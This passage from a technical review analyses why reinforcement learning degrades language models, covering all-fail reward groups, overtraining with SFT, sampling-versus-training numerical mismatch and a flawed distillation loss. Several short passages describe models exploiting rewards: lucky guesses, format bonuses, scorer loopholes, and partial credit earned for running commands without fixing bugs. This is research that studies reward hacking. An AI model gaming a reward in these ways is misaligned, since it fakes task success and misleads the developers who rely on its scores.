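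The same model sometimes fell into repetition loops when the software always chose the most probable next token. These loops occurred mostly early in training and were very rare by the end, so reinforcement learning can also remove degenerate output that a small model starts with.

### How often a group carries no signal

For the second kind of weakness, the important number is the chance $p$ that a single rollout earns the reward. If the $G$ rollouts in a group are independent, they all fail with probability

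$$(1-p)^G$$

The table gives this probability in percent.

| Success rate $p$ | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2 | 98.4 | 93.8 |
| 1% | 92.3 | 85.1 | 52.6 |
| 3.5% | 75.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 |
| 8.3% | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.4 |
| 16.6% | 23.4 | 5.5 | below 0.1 |

Groups in which every rollout succeeds also carry no signal, which adds $p^G$ to the total, but this term is negligible for a weak model. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate the success rate below which more than half of all groups carry no signal. It is 15.9 percent for groups of four, 8.3 percent for eight, 4.2 percent for sixteen and 2.1 percent for thirty-two. Doubling the group size roughly halves the threshold, but it also doubles the compute needed to generate rollouts.

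An average success rate can hide how little training signal a model gets. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem, about 43 percent of its groups of eight answers receive equal rewards and so carry no signal. If it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, the average is the same but no group carries any signal. Real tasks lie somewhere between. Tattersall's model began with 89 percent accuracy on the easiest multiplications and zero on the hardest, and in the first training run 58.7 percent of prompts produced eight equal rewards.

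A large share of silent groups doesn't necessarily ruin a run. Verma describes a run that trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, in which 70 percent of steps showed zero reward. Verma had decided to stop the run before noticing that the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

### What moves the model when every rollout fails

In GRPO, a group of outputs with equal rewards does not push the model in any direction. The arithmetic therefore does not support the common explanation that a weak model drifts into gibberish because it earns no reward.

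Experiments on problems that are too hard mostly show that the model stops learning. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained models on a graph search task that the starting model never solved, and learning stalled. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports little to no improvement from GRPO on problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. In one of Verma's early runs, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Verma describes that model as frozen, in contrast to a later one that degraded.

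If the model's text gets worse, the cause must therefore be something other than the reward signal on failed groups, possibly the KL penalty. Tattersall points out that when a prompt's eight rewards are equal, this penalty is the only term left in the objective, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. In the first run, which kept the penalty on all prompts, accuracy on the harder multiplications fell to zero more than halfway through training and later recovered. When Tattersall switched the penalty off for prompts with equal rewards, accuracy did not crash, and final accuracy on five-digit problems was 60 percent instead of 24. Tattersall ran each setting only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even if the penalty did cause the crash, it removed a skill by moving the model back towards its starting behaviour, so it would produce nonsense only if the starting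 model already wrote nonsense.

Verma makes the opposite claim, that a KL term acting alone makes a model collapse to 256 tokens of garbage because the optimizer minimizes the term by settling on one string. This can't be true of a KL term that works as intended, because minimizing it leads back to the reference model. The string that Kwa and colleagues found adds about 10 nats per token, and at that rate 256 tokens of garbage would raise the divergence to about 2,560 nats. A faulty implementation of the penalty could behave differently, but that would be a training fault.

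Aphale and Liu mention two other forces, optimizer momentum and weight decay, but neither looks large enough to turn sentences into gibberish. Common optimizers keep a running average of recent gradients, so the model's parameters keep changing for a while after the gradients reach zero. With the usual setting, which retains 90 percent of the average at each step, this adds the equivalent of about nine ordinary steps. Weight decay shrinks the parameters a little at every step. At the learning rate Aphale and Liu used, one millionth, even a fairly strong decay of 0.1 would shrink them by only 0.004 percent over 400 steps.

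Some training methods penalize failed text even when its whole group fails. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes rewards of +1 and −1 that the trainer centres across the whole batch instead of within each group. If 5 percent of a batch succeeds, the batch mean is −0.9 and every failed rollout gets −0.1. When a penalty makes one token less likely, most of the freed probability goes to tokens that were already likely. Junk would probably become much more likely only after many such penalties had lowered the probability of the sensible alternatives.

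Rare accidental rewards are a more direct route. Suppose a weak model solves a problem once in 1,000 rollouts and guesses the answer by luck once in 100. About ten of every eleven rewards then reinforce guessing, and a lone lucky rollout in a group of eight gets the largest possible advantage, +2.47. A stronger model makes lucky guesses too, but its real solutions far outnumber them. (Hard prompts also make a scorer's loopholes relatively more rewarding, which combines a weak model with a flawed reward.)

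Bonuses for format or length can affect a weak model similarly, because the model can earn them without solving anything. The clearest experiment on this used a model with half a billion parameters.

### Models below one billion parameters

In *No Supervision, No Problem*, Steringa trained four Qwen models with GRPO on GSM8K, five times each. A response earned 0.4 for putting its reasoning and answer in the right tags and another 0.6 if the answer was also correct. The three models with 1.5 billion parameters improved. Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy fell from 44.7 to 11.6 percent, although it earned the 0.4 for correct tags about as reliably as the larger models. Its responses shrank to about 30 tokens, compared with 90 to 100 for the larger models, and left out the intermediate steps.

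Steringa attributes the drop to limited capacity, since the small model learned the easy part of the reward and lost the hard part. But some of the drop may come from a change in the test. Before training, the model received the bare question, and the grader checked the last two numbers in its answer. After training, the model received a prompt with instructions about tags, and an answer outside the tags didn't count. The five runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points around a mean of 11.6.

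Other work shows models of this size improving. The blog post *Binary Beats Tiered* reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B went from 25 to 50 percent on GSM8K with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-0.8B on answering questions with a search tool. The untrained model's answers exactly matched the reference answer 9.2 percent of the time. After training, they matched 27.1 to 30.7 percent of the time on average, depending on the reward, and 35.2 percent in the best run.

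None of these three experiments graded coherence before and after training, which would settle the matter. Accuracy does limit how much of the output can be nonsense, since a model that answers half of all questions correctly can't be writing gibberish more than half the time. Steringa's small model could have written a lot of nonsense inside its tags, but short wrong answers would produce the same scores. Still, a low starting success rate and fewer than a billion parameters are not enough to make a model collapse.

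*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) has a better design for testing the effect of difficulty itself, though it used larger models. It trained Mistral-7B on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems. Performance got worse as the problems got harder, and on the hardest set the responses grew much longer without becoming more accurate, which the paper calls training collapse. Qwen-2.5-7B showed the reverse pattern, with its lowest accuracy after training on the easiest problems, so data that was too hard for one 7-billion-parameter model suited another. This is good evidence that a mismatch between model and task can spoil a run, but it doesn't establish that the output became nonsensical, because longer responses may be rambling and still legible.

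### A 14-billion-parameter model that shrank to four tokens

Verma reports the most extreme case of nonsense on a task that was too hard. In chapter 64 of the book, Qwen3-14B had to repair bugs in real software projects by issuing commands, and it received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. Within 30 steps, its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. This model is well above the usual size range for small models.

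The 14-billion-parameter model was weak only relative to the task. Verma found that on school arithmetic it was already close to the level of the stronger model meant to teach it. But it rarely managed to fix a bug in a full project, which requires finding the fault among many files and making a long series of correct edits.

Verma explains the collapse differently in different parts of the book. In Chapter 64, Verma attributes it to the task and suggests that the model settled on a short, safe output because success was out of reach. But a four-token failure earned the same 0 as a long one, so the reward did not favor short failures. The run also had no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so groups in which every rollout failed contributed nothing to the training updates, and the reward could affect the model only through the few groups that contained a success.

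A later chapter attributes the failure to the clipping rule, which limited increases and decreases in token probability equally. The book's table of settings suggests a third cause, the learning rate. The run used 0.00001, which is 10 to 20 times the rates Verma recommends for a model of this size. According to the table, this value makes small models collapse at about step 30.

The later runs support the explanations based on training settings. In the last one, Verma used a lower learning rate that declined over time, a clipping rule designed to preserve entropy, a KL penalty and partial credit for intermediate actions. Only about 5 percent of rollouts passed any test, so the model was still far too weak for the task, yet its outputs kept their full length until Verma stopped the run at step 146. The run doesn't isolate the cause, because several things changed at once, including the reward,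 but it does show that the same model could fail at the same kind of task without writing nonsense.

Most likely, the model's weakness made successes rare and the updates noisy, and the settings made each update too large. This is one practitioner's account, with a single run per configuration. Tool-using models can also collapse while they can still make correct calls, so a collapse on a hard task doesn't prove that the model was too weak for it.

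### Too much imitation before reinforcement learning

SFT, the usual remedy for a weak start, can also leave a model less suited to reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved it at five points, from 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data. They gave each version 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and repeated everything with three random seeds. For comparison, they did the same with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B at four points.

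Before reinforcement learning, more SFT raised the 3-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) from 15.1 to 18.7 percent. During reinforcement learning, however, the version with the least SFT did better. Its best score for solving a problem at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) was 80.6 percent, compared with 48.1 percent for the version with the most SFT. Its entropy was also 4.3 times as high as the other version's at step 10, and 12.3 times as high by step 400.

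Aphale and Liu explain this with a cycle of five stages, for which the evidence varies.

| Proposed stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| SFT lowers entropy | Measured: 0.227 nats with the least SFT, 0.120 with the most |
| Rollouts become nearly identical and success falls | Measured for success, which fell from 8.5 to 2.0 percent between steps 50 and 200 in one seed; inferred for similarity |
| Rewards within a group stop varying | Calculated from the success rate: 85 percent of groups carry no signal at 2 percent success |
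| The gradient nearly vanishes | Inferred |
| Momentum and weight decay erode the model further | Inferred |

The second stage is the weakest part of the account. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the first token of the response, which is little evidence of how similar whole programs are. Their scores suggest that the attempts still varied. At step 200 the model got 16 of 800 attempts right, and the pass@10 score of 17.6 percent implies that the correct attempts were spread over about a dozen problems. If the attempts had been nearly identical, the model would have solved a few problems every time and the rest never.

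The cycle also doesn't explain how the decline began. Low diversity doesn't by itself reduce average success, because a policy that writes the same program eight times succeeds as often as that program does. At the initial success rate of 18.7 percent, only about 19 percent of groups would have provided no signal, so the early updates must have made the model worse while most groups still provided one. The model also later recovered part of its ability, with pass@10 rising to 33.1 percent by step 400, which would be strange if the gradient had vanished.

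The larger model started with a pass@1 of at least 35 percent, far above the 8.3 percent threshold, and all four versions improved slightly. This result fits the calculation about silent groups, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm the cycle.

The effect also looks smaller in a more thorough test with 128 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model's pass@10 was 59.7 percent with the least SFT and 55.3 percent with the most. These scores don't measure coherence, so the study is evidence of lost ability, not of gibberish.

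Two attempted fixes failed, each tested with a single seed. A KL penalty of 0.01 lowered the peak scores of both versions tested. Label smoothing, which spreads a little of the training target evenly over the whole vocabulary, raised the starting pass@1 to 60 percent, the highest of any version, but the peak pass@10 in training fell to 21.4 percent, the lowest of any version.

### Repairs for a weak start

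A short round of SFT is still a reasonable first step when the model can't produce the right format or almost never succeeds. Aphale and Liu's results mainly favour stopping SFT early. In their more thorough test, both models did best after reinforcement learning when SFT had lasted about two passes through the data. Verma warns that the training loss can fall smoothly while the model still writes garbage on its own, because during SFT each prediction follows correct text from the example. Developers should therefore read freely generated samples before starting reinforcement learning.

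SFT is unnecessary when the model already succeeds often enough. Steringa's specialized 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model went from 71.8 to 78.7 percent without it. Tattersall also skipped SFT, after improving the prompt until the untrained model solved the easy problems in a format the checker could read. Improving the prompt takes almost no effort and is worth trying first.

Of the ways to get a model past zero reward, adding easier prompts has the most direct evidence. Prakash and Buvanesh found that denser rewards, incentives for variety and better ways of assigning credit to individual steps didn't help when the starting model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training data, without changing the algorithm, did help, and the model eventually solved the original task. Similarly, in Tattersall's first run, the untrained model solved no four-digit multiplications,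 but it solved 72 percent after training on a mixture of two- to five-digit problems. The best version, which also chose more problems near the limit of the model's current ability, reached 92 percent.

The mix of easy and hard problems has to change as the model improves. *POPE* (2026), which used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, warns that a model can keep sharpening on easy problems while it stops learning on hard ones. For much larger models, *Ring-Zero* (2026) recommends raising the difficulty as the model's ability grows.

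*Cog-DRIFT* instead rewrites the hard problems in easier forms. This can make rewards much more frequent, but it can also reward lucky guesses. With four answer choices, for instance, random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 90 percent of groups of eight attempts, and most of those successes would reflect no understanding.

The evidence on partial credit is mixed. In the search experiment with the 0.8-billion-parameter model, rewards for partial overlap with the reference answer beat an exact-match reward in all three seeds, even when the researchers scored the results by exact match. On GSM8K, however, *Binary Beats Tiered* found that a right-or-wrong reward did better than graded partial credit. In Verma's software-repair runs, partial credit for running commands and producing edits ended the all-zero groups, but the model learned to do these things without fixing more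 bugs. Partial credit probably helps when a higher partial score means that the answer is closer to correct, which is often true of overlap with a reference answer but not of the number of commands a model has run.

A stronger model can also supply the examples that a weak one cannot find. *Ring-Zero* reports that training a weaker model on solutions from a stronger, already trained one matched or exceeded long reinforcement learning on the weaker model. These models were all much larger than the small models considered here, but the student gained because it no longer depended on its own rare successes, which should matter even more for small models. Verma proposes a variant in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher supplies target probabilities for every token. In Verma's only reported test, on GSM8K, the score rose from 89.5 to 90.5 percent, which is within the noise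 for 200 problems. Verma did not show that the method could rescue the software-repair model.

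## Can training break a capable model under a sound reward?

Training can break a capable model even when the reward is sound. The best evidence comes from pairs of runs that used the same model, questions and reward and differed only in the software that sampled the text. In each pair, one run collapsed and the other kept improving. The researchers reported falling rewards but printed none of the collapsed text. Hao and colleagues documented much better how their tool-using models' output turned into nonsense, but the cause in that case is less certain.

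### Tool calls that shrank to control tokens

Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a multi-turn tool-use benchmark. An interaction could run to 30 turns, and the model received a reward only if the whole interaction was correct. Training took 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, with a KL penalty so weak (0.0001) that it probably had little effect.

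Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced healthy output at first, then polluted text, and finally empty tool calls. The reward dropped suddenly, and the KL divergence rose sharply and stayed high. Qwen3-1.7B was less unstable during training but also finished close to zero.

The reward did not favour this outcome. An empty tool call does nothing in the simulated system, so an interaction of only empty calls fails the check, and the measured reward fell as the model collapsed. Hao and colleagues' reward contains no penalties and gives an empty interaction the same 0 as any other failure. This conflicts with their suggestion, in an appendix, that a collapsed model cuts the interaction short to maximize reward or avoid penalties.

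Hao and colleagues' main explanation is that reinforcement learning raised the probability of control tokens too far. They measured the growth of the malformed patterns directly, but did not trace which updates caused it. The frequency of control tokens alone doesn't explain a net increase. Because these tokens occur in every rollout, they receive credit for successes more often than any particular word, but they also receive blame for every failure.

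They then compared several ways of adding correct examples to training. The table shows each model's average BFCL-V3 score, in percent, at the end of training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| SFT only | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0 | 1.5 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 17.25 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a correct solution in each group | 1.5 | 0 |
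| Reinforcement learning with hints for some rollouts | 0 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning alternating with SFT on failed questions | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| The same, with written reflections added | 25.75 | 19.5 |

In the standard sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, most of the improvement came from SFT, which brought Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 16.75 percent. Reinforcement learning then added half a percentage point. Qwen3-1.7B reached 20 percent after SFT but lost all of it during reinforcement learning, so SFT alone had not harmed the model.

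Alternating reinforcement learning with SFT worked for both models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had rounds of 50, 100 and 150 reinforcement learning steps, alternating with SFT on correct solutions to the questions that every rollout had failed. The SFT presumably restores the format before the damage builds up. In the version with reflections, GPT-5 mini also commented on the model's interactions, and the model trained on those comments too.

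Hao and colleagues conclude that multi-turn training may need larger learning rates than usual. But their comparison seems to have varied the rate mainly in the imitation stages, so it is poor evidence that larger reinforcement learning updates are safe.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used a different fix when training models to predict how a software environment responds to an agent. When the researchers cut each long interaction into several training samples, the samples shared a long opening and training collapsed quickly. Using only one turn from each interaction solved the problem.

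### How much ability survived

Hao and colleagues argue that the collapsed model could still use tools and that the damaged format hid this ability. To test this, they ran versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a second benchmark, ACEBench, which contains tools that were not in the training data. They presented the tasks both in the training format and in ACEBench's own template.

| Training | Score in the training format (%) | Score in the new format (%) |
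|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0 | 24.75 |
| SFT only | 24.1 | 0 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 6.5 | 0 |
| Alternating with SFT | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Alternating, with reflections | 25.8 | 12.0 |

The collapsed model scored zero in the familiar prompt format but almost matched the untrained model in the new one. General damage to the weights would have lowered both scores, so this is strong evidence that the collapse depended on the prompt format and that the model retained much of its ability.

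But all of the 24.75 points came from the simpler tasks. Every version, including the untrained model, scored zero on multi-turn tasks in the new format, so the test cannot show whether multi-step tool use survived. The model had little of this ability before training: it was capable at single calls but weak at the task it was training on. The test also does not show how the collapse began.

The remedies worsen the model's performance in the new format, which the BFCL-V3 scores don't show. SFT alone made the model unusable in that format, and the best alternating method left it with less than half of the untrained model's score. This may not matter to a developer who uses the same template in training and deployment, but anyone else should test both formats.

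### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

The hints that failed in these experiments point to a more general fault, a mismatch between the probability distribution that produced the text and the one used to compute the update. The model wrote two of every eight rollouts with a hint in its prompt. The trainer then deleted the hint and computed the update as though the policy had written the text without it. Inserting a correct solution into the group creates a similar problem, because the policy didn't write that solution at all. In both cases, the KL divergence rose far above its level in ordinary reinforcement learning.

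Most modern training runs have a milder version of this problem, because they sample rollouts and compute updates with separate programs. Computers round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and the two programs add in different orders. They may also store intermediate results at different precision.

The resulting differences are usually tiny, with occasional exceptions. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the sampling program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program gave a 56 percent probability to a colon followed by a blank line. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference stayed small, but the two programs' probabilities for the worst tokens in a batch differed by a factor of up to about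 2.7.

Rare tokens suffer the largest relative errors. Let $p$ be the probability that the training program gives to a sampled token and $q$ the probability that the sampling program gave it. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the ratio for a token with a probability of 99 percent is 1.001, an error of a tenth of a percent. For a token with a probability of 1 percent, the same $\varepsilon$ gives a ratio of 1.104, an error of about 10 percent.

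These errors don't simply average out, because they affect which tokens are sampled. If two tokens are equally rare according to the training program, but rounding in the sampling program makes one slightly more likely and the other slightly less, the first will appear in more rollouts. So a rare token that appears in a rollout is more likely to be one to which the sampling program gives too high a probability.

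The trainer then computes its update as if the rollouts followed its own probabilities, which in effect gives each response a weight of $q/p$ instead of 1. Token errors multiply over a long response, and systematic errors matter far more than random ones of the same size. If the sampling program's probabilities are 1 percent too high for each of 500 tokens, the response gets about 145 times its proper weight. Random errors of 1 percent in either direction would typically change the weight by only about 25 percent.

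After each update, the new weights go back to the sampling program, where the change may not have its intended effect. In the first ten steps of a run with Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the probabilities of 17.3 percent of tokens moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage. The next batch of rollouts then comes from this slightly wrong policy.

In principle, this mismatch could lead a model to produce nonsense. If the sampling program gives a stray token too high a probability, the token may appear in a few correct answers. Training would then raise its probability each time, making it appear more often. Experiments on the mismatch have measured rewards and probabilities, but none has tracked a stray token through this process.

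### Removing the mismatch

The study that compared the two Qwen3-8B continuations introduced VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly, to test whether the mismatch alone can cause a collapse. VeXact uses the trainer's model code and adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which makes it somewhat slower. The study compared it with vLLM, a widely used sampling program, and kept everything else the same.

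The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple method that makes one update per batch and has no clipping rule that could hide the effect. With vLLM, the reward of Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534. Qwen3-1.7B was also much more stable with VeXact.

GRPO brings in a complication. Its clipping rule needs each token's probability at sampling time, and trainers obtain this earlier value in two ways. Some recompute it in the training program, and others use the value that the sampling program recorded. Both failed with Qwen3-1.7B:

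| Source of the earlier probability | Course of the training reward |
|---|---|
| Training program recomputes it | Fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then fell to nearly zero by about step 1,665 |
| Sampling program records it | Fell to about 0.4 and did not reach zero |
| VeXact, where the two values agree | Stayed around 0.93 |

Recomputing the probabilities fails because the rollouts weren't sampled from the recomputed ones. This distorts the update, and the distortion was larger for tokens with a negative advantage than for those with a positive one. Using the recorded probabilities avoids that error, but the optimizer still improves the training program's version of the policy, and part of the improvement doesn't carry over to the sampling program.

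The difference between vLLM and VeXact held with two more random seeds, with another set of mathematics questions and with Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison changes only the sampling software, so it establishes that a training fault can ruin a small model under a sound reward. The near-zero reward in mathematics does not show whether the ruined models wrote gibberish, since both broken text and fluent wrong answers could score that low.

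Estimates of the KL divergence between successive policies, the usual warning sign, were also unreliable. In the run that recomputed probabilities, they stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

Few developers will accept slower sampling throughout a run, so they usually correct for the mismatch afterwards. The trainer multiplies each token's update by $p/q$, which in theory cancels the error, but a few tokens have enormous ratios. Yu and colleagues calculated for one trained model that the exact correction raised the theoretical limit on the update's error more than twentyfold compared with no correction. Trainers therefore cap the ratio, and they can also reject whole responses whose accumulated mismatch is too large. Qwen3-1.7B came closest to the VeXact run when the trainer did both. Rejection worked better when the trainer based it on the ratio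 between the two programs' probabilities than on the ratio from the clipping rule, which also reflects how far the policy has moved.

### Disagreement about the root cause

Researchers have suspected the mismatch since at least September 2025, when Liu, Li and colleagues published *When Speed Kills Stability*. Four of their GRPO runs with Qwen3-14B-Base had failed with exploding gradients, and the usual fixes had not helped. Even the runs that made a single update per batch failed, so they looked beyond the learning algorithm to the software underneath. They have since narrowed the post's claims to the runs that support them. Researchers still disagree about why such small numerical differences ruin some runs but not others.

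Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, blame rare tokens. They prove that if rounding changes each of the raw scores behind the token probabilities by at most $\epsilon$, the logarithm of a token's probability changes by at most about

$$2\epsilon\,(1-p)$$

This limit is close to zero for a near-certain token and close to $2\epsilon$ for a rare one. The proposed remedy is to prune every token that is less than about 1/440,000 as likely as the most likely token at that position. In a test on Qwen3-14B-Base, the uncorrected run collapsed early, while the run with pruning stayed stable. The best run combined pruning with a rule for ignoring badly mismatched samples. Its score on the 2025 AIME was 26.55 percent above the uncorrected run's peak.

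The formula supports this remedy less strongly than it appears to. A token with a probability of 10 percent already has 90 percent of the maximum error limit, so the formula does not single out the extremely rare tokens that the method removes. Pruning might work simply because it keeps junk out of the rollouts. Responses in this experiment could run to 16,384 tokens. If the excluded tokens had a combined probability of 1 in 10,000 at each position, a response of that length would contain 1.6 of them on average.

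Yu and colleagues found that the numerical error $\varepsilon$ had nearly the same spread for near-certain and unlikely tokens in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. But the same error changes the probability ratio more when the token is unlikely, so a fixed cap on the ratio acts mostly on unlikely tokens, including sound ones. Yu and colleagues replace it with a cap of $1+\lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, which is tightest for near-certain tokens. Among the corrections they compared, theirs had the best average score on mathematics for all three models tested.

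They also found that large errors were much more common in the mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one, partly because the two programs sometimes route the same token to different subnetworks. Small models are mostly dense, so their mismatch should be milder. But the Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B runs with vLLM still went wrong, even though both models are dense.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) blame the size of the updates. In their run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the mismatch grew along with the noise in the gradient, and accuracy collapsed at around step 300. When they cut the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001, the mismatch stayed small, although the two programs still rounded differently. A fixed numerical error would not depend on the learning rate in this way. Training still collapsed when they used FP16, a number format that keeps more digits than the usual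 BF16.

A simple calculation supports using a lower learning rate. The progress from one update grows in proportion to the learning rate, while the damage from noise grows with the square of the learning rate. Cutting the rate to a tenth therefore cuts the progress from each update to about a tenth and the damage to about a hundredth.

Zhang and colleagues wait for a warning sign before lowering the learning rate, because starting with a tiny rate would waste the stable early part of a run. The sign is a jump in average response length, which in their runs roughly tripled, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, well before the collapse. They prove that the error in the update can grow with the square of the length, so a tripling raises the upper bound on that error ninefold. Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value.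 Each interval is about 1.8 times as long as the time from the start of training to the jump in length.

This prevented collapse in both models tested, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. In the smaller model, where the jump came at around step 110, intervals of 125 and 204 steps worked, but 250 steps only delayed the collapse. The factor of 1.8 comes from these same two models, so developers should treat it as a starting point. Longer responses can also be a sign of better reasoning.

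*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) offers a fourth explanation. It attributes the growing mismatch in mixture-of-experts models to training objectives that give individual tokens the wrong credit, which gives the optimizer a false signal.

These explanations are partly compatible, and *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* and *Beyond Precision* share five authors. The VeXact runs stayed stable without a cut in the learning rate, as did the runs of Zhang and colleagues without matching software. Both results make sense if a collapse requires both a numerical difference and updates large enough to make it grow.

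The evidence that the mismatch is a cause is stronger, because VeXact changes only the mismatch, whereas a lower learning rate stabilizes many kinds of unstable training. But the VeXact experiments do not explain why the mismatch grows during a run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training moves the weights into a region where small numerical errors have larger effects, but they have not tested this hypothesis.

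Hao and colleagues did not measure the mismatch in their tool-using models, so these findings don't settle what happened to those models. The mismatch may have contributed, because the models had long interactions and were trained at a learning rate of 0.000001, the same rate at which Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed.

### Faults in models below half a billion parameters

Very small models can have more basic problems. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained five models with 70 to 410 million parameters on three text collections and describe three faults. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that trains an additional component to predict rewards, and took the scores from a learned reward model.

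In the first fault, no parameters are trained. Developers often leave a model's original weights fixed and train a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. Some versions of the common software load an existing adapter as untrainable without warning. The program still samples rollouts and computes a loss, but the policy never changes. When Haque and colleagues reproduced this with Pythia-70M, the reward stayed constant. This fault cannot make a model start writing nonsense, but a model that already did so will continue, and a developer could easily conclude that it is too weak to learn. Merging the old adapter into the weights and attaching a new one fixes the problem.

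The second fault is numerical. BF16 stores only about two to three significant decimal digits. PPO computes a probability ratio by exponentiating the difference between two log-probabilities, so rounding errors can distort the ratio. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, Haque and colleagues saw ratios above a million within the first few optimization steps, followed by crashes. They fixed this by using 32-bit numbers throughout the PPO stage.

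Rounding the two log-probabilities cannot produce such ratios by itself. Near −10, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.0625 apart, so rounding both numbers changes the ratio by about 6 percent at most. A ratio of a million requires a difference of 13.8 between the log-probabilities. Either larger errors arose earlier in the calculation, or the policy really had changed a great deal. The second explanation is plausible because Haque and colleagues define the ratio relative to the model from before reinforcement learning, whereas PPO normally uses the policy that generated the rollouts.

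The third fault is the one that leads to incoherent text. Occasional extreme rewards, combined with unbounded KL penalties, produce huge advantages, and a single update can then push the policy towards text that is very improbable under the reference model. Haque and colleagues rescale the rewards and limit them to three standard deviations from the mean. They also skip any minibatch whose average probability ratio exceeds 5, and restore the previous weights if an update produces invalid numbers. They attribute this fault partly to errors in the reward model, so it is not purely a training fault.

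With all the repairs in place, none of the 15 combinations of model and text collapsed in 250 steps. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, stayed within 15 percent of its value before reinforcement learning. It is less clear which repair mattered, because Haque and colleagues tested removing them only on Pythia-70M, and the run that failed in its first small batch lacked both a reference model and the other protections. The repairs stabilized training more often than they improved the reward, which rose significantly in only three of the 15 combinations.

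### Repetition while the loss keeps falling

A much larger model has degenerated in training that used no reward. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used distillation, much like the variant that Verma proposes for weak models. A student model worked on software repairs, which no scorer judged during training, and the optimizer moved its next-token probabilities towards a teacher model's at each point in the student's text.

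One version of the loss compared the two models only on the student's $K$ most likely tokens at each position. With this loss, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 35.9 to 39.4 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, but GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, began to repeat itself severely. Its loss decreased overall as the repetition increased, so a developer watching only the loss would have thought training was going well.

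He and colleagues found a flaw in the loss that may be responsible. At each position it equals

$$\sum_{v\in \text{top }K} \frac{p(v)}{Z}\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p$ now stands for the student's probabilities, $q$ for the teacher's, and $Z$ for the student's total probability on the $K$ tokens, which the optimizer treats as a constant. The gradient has two parts. One moves the student towards the teacher, and the other lowers the student's total probability on the $K$ tokens. If the sum covered the whole vocabulary, the second part would vanish, because probabilities always add up to 1. With only $K$ tokens it remains even when student and teacher agree perfectly, and it pushes probability onto tokens that the loss doesn't check.

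For example, if the student agrees with the teacher and the $K$ tokens hold nearly all the probability, the loss is about zero. If the student then moves half of its probability onto thousands of unchecked tokens and keeps the proportions among the $K$ tokens, every ratio inside the logarithm becomes one half and the loss falls to about −0.69, even though the student is now much worse.

This explains how text can get worse while the loss falls, but it doesn't fully explain repetition. Moving probability onto many unlikely tokens should make the output more random, not more repetitive. The entropy of GLM-4.5-Air did rise at first, as expected, but then it fell sharply. He and colleagues offer the flaw only as a potential cause. They suspect that it did less harm to Qwen3.5-9B because that student agreed more closely with its teacher.

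The remedy was a loss that compares the student and teacher only on the token the student generated, and raises or lowers the student's probability for that token according to the teacher's probability for it. With this loss, GLM-4.5-Air showed no repetition, and its score on a multilingual test of software repair rose from 41.6 to 45.0 percent.

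## Why do weak ability and a flawed reward often act together?

Training reinforces a lone opening brace only if the policy sometimes writes one and the judge accepts it. When a small model collapses into writing braces, the collapse may therefore have required both a weak model and a flawed reward.

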